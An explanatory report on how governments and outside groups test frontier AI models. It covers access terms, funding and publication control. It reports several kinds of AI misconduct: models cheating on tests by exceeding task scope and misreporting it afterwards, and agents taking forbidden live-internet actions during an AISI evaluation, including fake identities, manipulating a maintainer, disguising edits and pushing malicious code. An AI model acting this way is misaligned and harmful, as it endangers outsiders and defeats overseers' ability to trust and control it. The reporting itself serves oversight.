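When Anthropic made Petri public, with first results for 14 leading models, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had built it on the Inspect framework from UK AISI, a government institute. AISI had already used an early version of Petri in its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharing tools is efficient, and Petri's code is public, so AISI could inspect and change it. But if Petri misses a problem, Anthropic and AISI may both miss it.

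Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. The current version works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a chosen behaviour in more depth. An add-on called Dish can test a model with the instructions and software that surround it in real use, which should make the test harder for the model to recognise. The handover gives other developers more reason to trust Petri, although Anthropic's original choices will probably shape it for some time.

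### Who pays for this work

METR depends mainly on donations, including a large grant through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. It has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Not taking payment protects METR from the most direct conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies' cooperation for its most detailed work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

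Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given grants to both the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. It also helped pay for Cybench and CVE-Bench, so tests from apparently unrelated groups can share a funder. There is no sign that it influenced the tests' results, but a funder that supports this many test writers can affect which dangers get tests.

The British government pays for UK AISI's work, including RepliBench and AISI's part in AgentHarm. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for the tests and tools they wrote. Gray Swan sells AI security, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board.

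## What have the British and American government institutes published?

UK AISI and CAISI have both tested leading American models before release. Five of UK AISI's six reports on a single model are about American models, but every model report CAISI has published since mid-2025 is about a Chinese developer. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so their evidence depends partly on what companies and the White House will allow.

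### Mandates, money and powers

UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of building up evidence about the most advanced AI to inform policy in Britain and abroad. That job covered both open-source and restricted systems from the start. The institute also funds other people's research through its Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had £27 million, some of it from outside partners, and had chosen its first 60 projects.

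AISI had just over 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the institute. This is a total rather than an annual budget, but it is a lot of money for a body that mainly runs tests and publishes research.

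The American institute began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's NIST. According to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans in June 2025 to turn it into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It was later renamed CAISSI, probably in September 2026. NIST was still using the name CAISI in July, and by 30 September it had changed the title of its general page on AI to *Super intelligence*. NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI" in its newest documents.

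CAISI's mandate covers much more than dangerous capabilities. NIST also expects it to assess the state of international competition in AI, study the adoption of foreign systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models, and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. These duties help explain which reports it publishes.

The American institute's budget is harder to establish. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) gives an initial figure of $10 million, but it is a weak source, a partly machine-written wiki, and the figure predates both renamings. CAISI's own page gives neither a budget nor a headcount. If the $10 million is about right, the American institute started with far less than the increase its British counterpart has just received.

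Both institutes rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, and CAISI's mandate refers to "voluntary agreements" with them. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but would not rule out legislation.

### What UK AISI has published

On 25 November 2026 AISI's blog listed 97 posts, dated from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. Sorting them by title and summary gives these totals:

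| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Tests of one named model | 6 |
| Findings or trends across several models | 8 |
| Methods, tools and other research | 51 |
| News, plans, partnerships and incidents | 32 |

The first total is fairly clear-cut, although it excludes an October post on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved during an incident at the institute. The other types are harder to separate, and another reader might classify several posts differently.

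AISI mostly publishes on how to test, and much less often on how a particular model performed. The 51 posts on methods and research include Inspect and its add-ons, statistical tools, new benchmarks, ways of attacking safeguards, and a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber skills. Some of this work affects how people should interpret any tester's results. With Irregular, AISI found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. It later showed that raising the budget can change how fast AI appears to be improving. Two testers with different token budgets may therefore disagree about a model even if neither has made a mistake.

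AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best-known trend report, was published in December 2025 and draws on two years of testing. AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of cyber task they could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In biology and chemistry, the best systems were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, although one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

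These figures describe the field rather than particular products. Readers can learn that safeguards vary enormously, but not which company had the weak ones, and they cannot compare an unnamed model's score with the one in its developer's system card. AISI had probably promised some confidentiality in return for access, and a trend report at least lets it publish something from tests that would otherwise stay private.

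The figures also went out of date quickly. In a later post on autonomous hacking, AISI found that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends.

In 2026, AISI more often named the models it tested. Four of the six single-model reports appeared that year, as did several comparisons that name the models. In its first year, AISI had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, which partly explains why American models dominate the list.

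### What the American institute has published

A search of NIST's news lists and report pages up to 5 December 2026 found seven reports, six on a single model and one on several models from the same developer. Three were joint reports with UK AISI. NIST's list of the institute's news for 2024 to May 2026 omits the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, so a count from that list alone would be too low. The two institutes have covered ten subjects between them, listed here in rough order of publication.

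| Subject | Developer's country | Weights | UK AISI report | US report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | US | Closed | Joint | Joint |
| OpenAI o1 | US | Closed | Joint | Joint |
| Several DeepSeek models | China | Open | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | Closed | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Closed | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | No | Yes |
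| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | China | Open | Joint | Joint |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | Closed | Yes | No |

The American institute published its two stand-alone reports on American models in November and December 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Since becoming CAISI in June 2025, it has published five more, all on Chinese open-weight models.

CAISI has continued to test American models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in its work with American developers, some of them on unreleased advanced models. By then CAISI had published stand-alone reports on only two American models. One report can cover several evaluations, so these numbers do not give an exact publication rate, but most of this work has clearly not led to a public report.

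Some of the findings also reach the public through developers' system cards, which sometimes mention government testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for instance, briefly noted that both institutes had tested the model before release but gave none of their scores. Such passages are scattered across many companies' documents, and the developer decides how much detail to include. These passages are a poor substitute for a government's own report on an American model.

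The reports on Chinese models also include American models for comparison. The American scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment are government findings, so the government has published some findings on American models. But CAISI chose those tests to show how far behind a Chinese model was, not whether an American model is safe to release.

CAISI's choice of tests also reflects its broader mandate. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes two hacking benchmarks, tests of software engineering, science and mathematics, and a "CCP alignment score" for how closely models' answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Only part of such a report is an evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

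Much of this pattern has an innocent explanation. Anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results without permission, while a company that lends the government an unreleased model with its safeguards removed will usually want confidentiality. Some of the work under CAISI's agreements may also be classified. But UK AISI depends on voluntary access too, and it has published reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the difference seems to be at least partly a choice by the American government.

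CAISI and its predecessor have also published at least ten pieces of guidance or research on methods. The early ones include two drafts of guidelines to help developers manage risks from misuse of their models. The later NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results, and NIST AI 800-4 lists the problems people have in monitoring AI after release. NIST has since added practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing.

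### Five models that cheated

In July 2026 UK AISI published a study of how models behave during its capture-the-flag tests, which limit what a model may do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The models that cheated had not been prompted to do so.

An AI monitor read each run in full and flagged possible cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand. It probably still missed some cheating, so the results are minimum figures.

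Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, which are based on 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of this table, but it could easily explain the gaps between adjacent entries. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI takes this as a sign that the details of training, including alignment training, affect cheating more than ability does. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it.

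The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their target, and probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old logs in 2025 and found lower rates of this behavior on two public benchmarks, but they studied older models and different tasks.

AISI also asked the models about their behaviour afterwards. They did not reliably admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not dependable either, because it often did not mention the cheating. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI has unusually good access for a tester, but it did not have the developer's full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both models out of this part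 of the analysis.

Every model tried to cheat, but AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This is reassuring about the results published so far, but will become less so if models get better at hiding what they do, as AISI thinks they might.

In one case, AISI accidentally gave the model an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI tightened its security.

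### The incident in AISI's own tests

On 28 July, a week after that study appeared, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how staff investigated and found that an AI agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

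AISI compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agent that targeted the open-source project researched its maintainers, then created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone. AISI acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on a person being careful.

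Mythos 5 did something of this kind in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These counts aren't reliable estimates of how often the models normally misbehave, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort. The runs also affected each other, since one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused.

The test conditions also made this behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

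The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can do this without being asked, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere. It also shows a risk of strong elicitation that test scores do not measure. Open internet access and disabled filters make a capability result more trustworthy, but they can also endanger outsiders.

AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It planned to monitor tests as they ran, control network access more closely, and require a specific justification for any internet access. AISI also began auditing past tests for similar behaviour and asked METR to review the incident independently.

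The incident report gives no date for a restart, but AISI was testing again by 28 September. It then reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained, which suggests a gradual return to full testing.

Developers may now attach more conditions to access. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI promised to review its procedures for outside testing, including when testers may connect its models to the internet and when they must stop. Irregular also had an incident on 29 July while testing an OpenAI model. Tighter rules would be understandable after two incidents in two days, but they would also give OpenAI more say over how outsiders test its products.

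### How American testing became a White House matter

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day.

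According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other parts of government can take part in the testing. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. These arrangements give officials better evidence, but the public may see very little of it.

President Trump's executive order 14409 of 2 June moved part of the work further from public view. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release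 such a model to "other trusted partners", a step that may come well before the public release.

The order does not name CAISI. It gives NIST's director only a consulting role, on behalf of the Commerce Department. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists the addition of this role as one of two notable changes from a draft in May. The other was to the length of access, which the draft had set at up to 90 days and some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14.

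The order covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons, and it expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. Developers still have a good reason to agree to requests. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

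The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that already work with the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Involving the centres would make each assessment slower and more expensive, though many of them already have the secure facilities and staff needed.

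The proposal is sensible as a check on errors. But these centres depend on the Defense Department for their work, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Their assessments would probably stay classified too, so outside researchers would still have nothing to examine.

CAISSI has moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would transfer there. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

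### The dispute over British access

Cairncross's office also made a request that threatened the British institute's work. On 24 September Politico reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

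Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute that month. It had announced that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were released publicly on 22 September. UK AISI could presumably still test the versions ordinary customers use, but it would have lost the chance to find problems before release, and perhaps access to versions without safeguards.

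There is a reasonable case for letting the US government test a model first if it can find serious flaws in American systems, because officials may want to fix those flaws before anyone else learns of them. The case for delaying an ally's safety tests until after release is much weaker. UK AISI publishes more about American models than CAISI does, so the request would also have reduced what the public could learn about those models.

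The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had already withdrawn the request. Developers could once again give the British institute early access without going against the White House. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had commented when the story appeared, so the only evidence for the reversal was the Telegraph's reporting.

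News reports spanning less than three weeks described two changes in UK AISI's access, while British law stayed the same. The kind of legislation that Narayan has declined to rule out might help, but Britain would have difficulty enforcing it against an American company whose own government had told it to wait.

### Uplift studies and the other institutes

Uplift studies in biology have varied widely in size and design. On 24 November 2026 the American institute, CAISSI, published its most recent work on methods, a first public draft of guidance on how to run such studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), as the draft is titled, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Common methods would make it easier to compare a developer's trial with an outsider's, if both published enough detail.

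Other governments' institutes have so far contributed more to joint work than to the public record on individual models. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but, like the British and American bodies, has dropped "safety" from its name. After the 2025 joint exercise to which Kenya contributed tasks, members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared testing practices. UK AISI also has separate agreements with partners including Australia's and Canada's institutes.

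## Which outside testers do developers invite, and on what terms?

A few outside groups repeatedly test unreleased models. Besides the British and American government institutes, the main ones are METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and FAR.AI. All six tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The developer usually decides how long testers have the model, which version they see and what they can publish, and those terms largely determine how useful their results are.

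The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 safety index, published on 2 December, compared outside testing at eight companies, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers newer models. Both indexes rely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer | Outside testers in late 2025 | Outside testers in July 2026 |
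|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular (then Pattern Labs), Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft's red team, CAISI, UK AISI | GPT-5.5: Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: Apollo Research, UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.7: UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: used outsiders, named none | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
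| Meta | Llama 4: mentioned none | Muse Spark: Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design |
| xAI | Grok 4: used outsiders, named none | Grok 4.1: named none |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese state research academy | GLM 5: commissioned none |
| DeepSeek | R1: mentioned none | V4: mentioned none |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: mentioned none | Qwen 3.5 Max: mentioned none |

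Google DeepMind and Meta have become more open about which outside testers they use, while the lists of testers for OpenAI and Anthropic have become shorter. But a list for one model can leave out other outside testing. METR later tested Fable 5.1's ability to automate AI research, according to Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes Irregular as Anthropic's partner for cyber evaluations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names UK AISI and Apollo Research as testers of that model, and SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

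A developer can list many outside testers and still get little independent checking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs an outsider might do: check the developer's own evaluations, test the model with different methods, or lend the developer expertise it lacks. Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped Meta identify biological threats, design experiments and interpret the results, and much of that sounds like lending expertise. Apollo Research's tests of deception and loss of control are closer to an independent check. Scale AI tested whether Muse Spark resists harmful requests, but it is not a disinterested outsider, because Meta bought about half of the company in 2025.

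### The six recurring testers

| Tester | Legal form and funding | Paid by developers? | Examples of models tested by invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; donations | No, but accepts free access and computing credits | OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; Anthropic's Fable 5.1 |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit as of January 2026; grants, including from Coefficient Giving | Probably | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra; Claude Sonnet 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro; Muse Spark |
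| SecureBio | Nonprofit; grants, including from Sentinel Bio | Probably | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra; Muse Spark |
| Irregular | Company; venture capital and fees | Yes | OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4; Muse Spark |
| Gray Swan | Company; sells AI security | Not disclosed | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit; mainly grants | Not disclosed | OpenAI's GPT-5 |

Each outside group has its speciality. For GPT-5, METR looked at automated AI research, sabotage and whether the model could copy itself and survive on its own. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive actions, and SecureBio combined automated biology tests with manual red-teaming. Irregular tested hacking skills, including the ability to avoid detection. Gray Swan and FAR.AI mainly tested safeguards. Gray Swan provided an online arena for attempts to break them, and FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that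 would make the model give biological help or defeat its protections as a whole.

The "probably" in the table comes from OpenAI's answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. OpenAI said that it offers to pay every outside assessor and that some decline. It listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it or material commercial dependence on it. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular appear only on its list of testers without governance ties. This suggests they take money from OpenAI and that the money matters to them, although OpenAI gave no amounts. Google DeepMind also pays testers for their time.

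Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but testers still depend on developers for repeat business and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this with financial auditing before Enron collapsed. The energy company was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design. A similar conflict could arise in AI when a group helps a developer choose its biology tests and later assesses that developer's model, though nothing here shows that this has distorted a result.

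The same paper lists other ways to pay, such as a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers, who would lose money if the assessment were wrong. It recommends none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

These groups are also small. By the paper's rough estimate, METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the start of 2026 and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. The field of specialised safety testing, including government institutes, probably employed only a few hundred people. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who have an interest in more outside testing, but developers also say that qualified testers are scarce.

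### The terms that decide what a test is worth

The simplest term is how long testers have access to the model. OpenAI's longest continuous period of outside access before release was between two and three weeks for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind reported a similar period for Gemini 3.1 Pro, shorter than the three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

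Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week or two, a tester can run existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Finding no dangerous abilities in a short test is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, though a short test can still show that one exists.

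Testers also need to know which version they have. Training often continues while they work, so an early snapshot can behave differently from the released model. OpenAI gave testers both early snapshots and the final candidates for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave UK AISI a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 4.5, testers sent Anthropic early findings, which it then tried to reproduce on other snapshots and the final version. This is a reasonable way to deal with a changing model, but it left the last step to the developer.

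Google DeepMind gave its outside testers Gemini 3.1 Pro with the separate filters turned off, but the model still had its training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers helpful-only versions, which lack that training and so are better suited to capability tests.

Access to a model's written reasoning can help testers tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and may show that the model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI says it gives this access to testers who need it. UK AISI had access to Opus 4.7's full reasoning for its alignment tests.

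Smaller practical problems can also spoil a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists very low query limits, model updates during an evaluation, and providers switching to a weaker version without notice when their systems are overloaded. Companies also often decline to rule out training on the tester's questions, which could make the next test useless. Some now offer protection against this. Google DeepMind keeps no record of testers' inputs and outputs unless the testers agree to share them, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically possible.

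Outside testing that finishes before a model's public release can still be too late to affect the developer's decision to use the model widely inside the company. OpenAI had already deployed GPT-5.5 widely inside the company when outside testing finished. Outside testers of Muse Spark finished before Meta began using the model broadly inside the company, so their findings could in principle have affected that decision as well as the public release.

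### Who approves publication

OpenAI lets anyone publish the results of tests they run on its released models. Results from before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system card includes about their work, but it lets testers check its summaries for factual errors. Google DeepMind has the final say over its model cards and writes its own high-level summaries. Anthropic's testers may publish their reports after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them. The Future of Life Institute found no stated terms for Meta.

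METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website at the time. A developer has good reason to check a report for secrets, but approval by a communications team is harder to defend because that team's job includes protecting the company's reputation. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take this into account, which they can't do when a system card gives only a sentence or two about an outside test.

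OpenAI says that some testers, including government ones, themselves prefer to keep their full findings private. A detailed account of how to defeat a biological safeguard would also be dangerous to publish. Readers can't easily tell whether an omission protected the public, the developer's trade secrets or its reputation.

Individual researchers often work under similar restrictions. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five test questions on biological risk. Participants had to apply or be invited, and a confidentiality agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and any findings. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak in its private programme. Participants can say publicly that they took part but can disclose little else. These programmes help developers fix weaknesses but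 add little to the public evidence.

### Three levels of access

"Outside testing" can mean anything from a few days of ordinary queries to months inside a company. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make the term more precise, each of which includes what the previous one offers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including helpful-only ones; written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, and statements about internal test results | At least 20 working days |
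| AL2 | Further training on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks words; the probabilities it gives them; filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests; tool and data settings | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings and filters; further training with a goal the tester defines | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

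The extra access in AL2 can make rare behaviour much easier to detect. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing it. A tester who can read the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of that answer directly. Further training can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

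With AL3 access, testers could look for signs of deception inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this with a closed model. Most of the evidence that this access works comes from open-weight models.

They match the levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation of a loosely worded code, based on public information. By their table, even the well-documented testing of GPT-5.5 fell short of AL1, because its three weeks included at most 15 working days, too few for that level. The longest access Google gave testers to Gemini 2.5 Pro might have been long enough, as might the more than five weeks xAI gave for Grok 4, but xAI named no tester who could confirm it.

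### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can support, because a tester can have excellent access to one model and still know little about the company that built it.

- **AAL-1, limited assurance.** Auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, see some private information and largely accept what the company tells them.
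- **AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Auditors spend months reproducing some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a sustained deception.
- **AAL-3, high assurance.** Auditors work with the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine any decision.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance.** Several independent teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its hardware and make unannounced visits, with the aim of detecting deliberate deception.

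The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026. It forecast that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would become feasible in 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon.

Few tests had reached even the lowest level, and the paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first that did. METR saw an unredacted version of a relevant safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute looked at nine companies' flagship models and found no mention that any of the companies had hired an outsider to verify its own dangerous-capability evaluations of these models. METR's later work with Anthropic's internal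 data on AI research suggests that access is improving, at least for METR at Anthropic.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' main worry is security. The Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that a tester who sees the probabilities a model gives to words can work out details of its architecture. A dishonest tester could also use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and one who works for several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

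They reply that testers can do much of this work through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive documents, developers could use supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file, as other industries already do. They argue that AL2 is clearly within reach today, which is plausible because companies have offered most of its components before, though not always together. Some newer privacy tools are less ready because they can be slow on large models, and some require everyone involved to be online at once.

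Besides leaks, testing carries the risk that a model will reach real systems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test machines connected to the internet. The incidents support developers' demand that testers have strong security, but they don't justify excluding outsiders altogether, because developers' own tests have also gone wrong and the misunderstanding involved both companies.

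Developers also point out that staff have to set up the access and answer questions, and that a longer test might delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person at the company and standard terms, so the parties don't have to negotiate everything afresh. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and RAND, formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on such standards. The forum's first standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. These measures would save time, but they wouldn't remove the commercial pressure to release a model as soon as it is ready.

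The shortage of qualified testers is the hardest of these objections to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the field could not yet audit every leading developer at the highest levels, but says broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable. Developers could ease the shortage by giving testers more notice and time.

### What the law requires

The EU code comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, that access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission.

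A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. With so few testers available, the second exception could apply often, depending on how strictly regulators read "reasonable". Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026, though Meta later named more outside testers for Muse Spark than any other company in the July comparison.

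American state laws require less. When large developers release a new or substantially changed model, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require them to report how far outside evaluators were involved. These reporting clauses don't require developers to invite any evaluators, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the outcome. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and must disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report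 within 30 days of receiving it.

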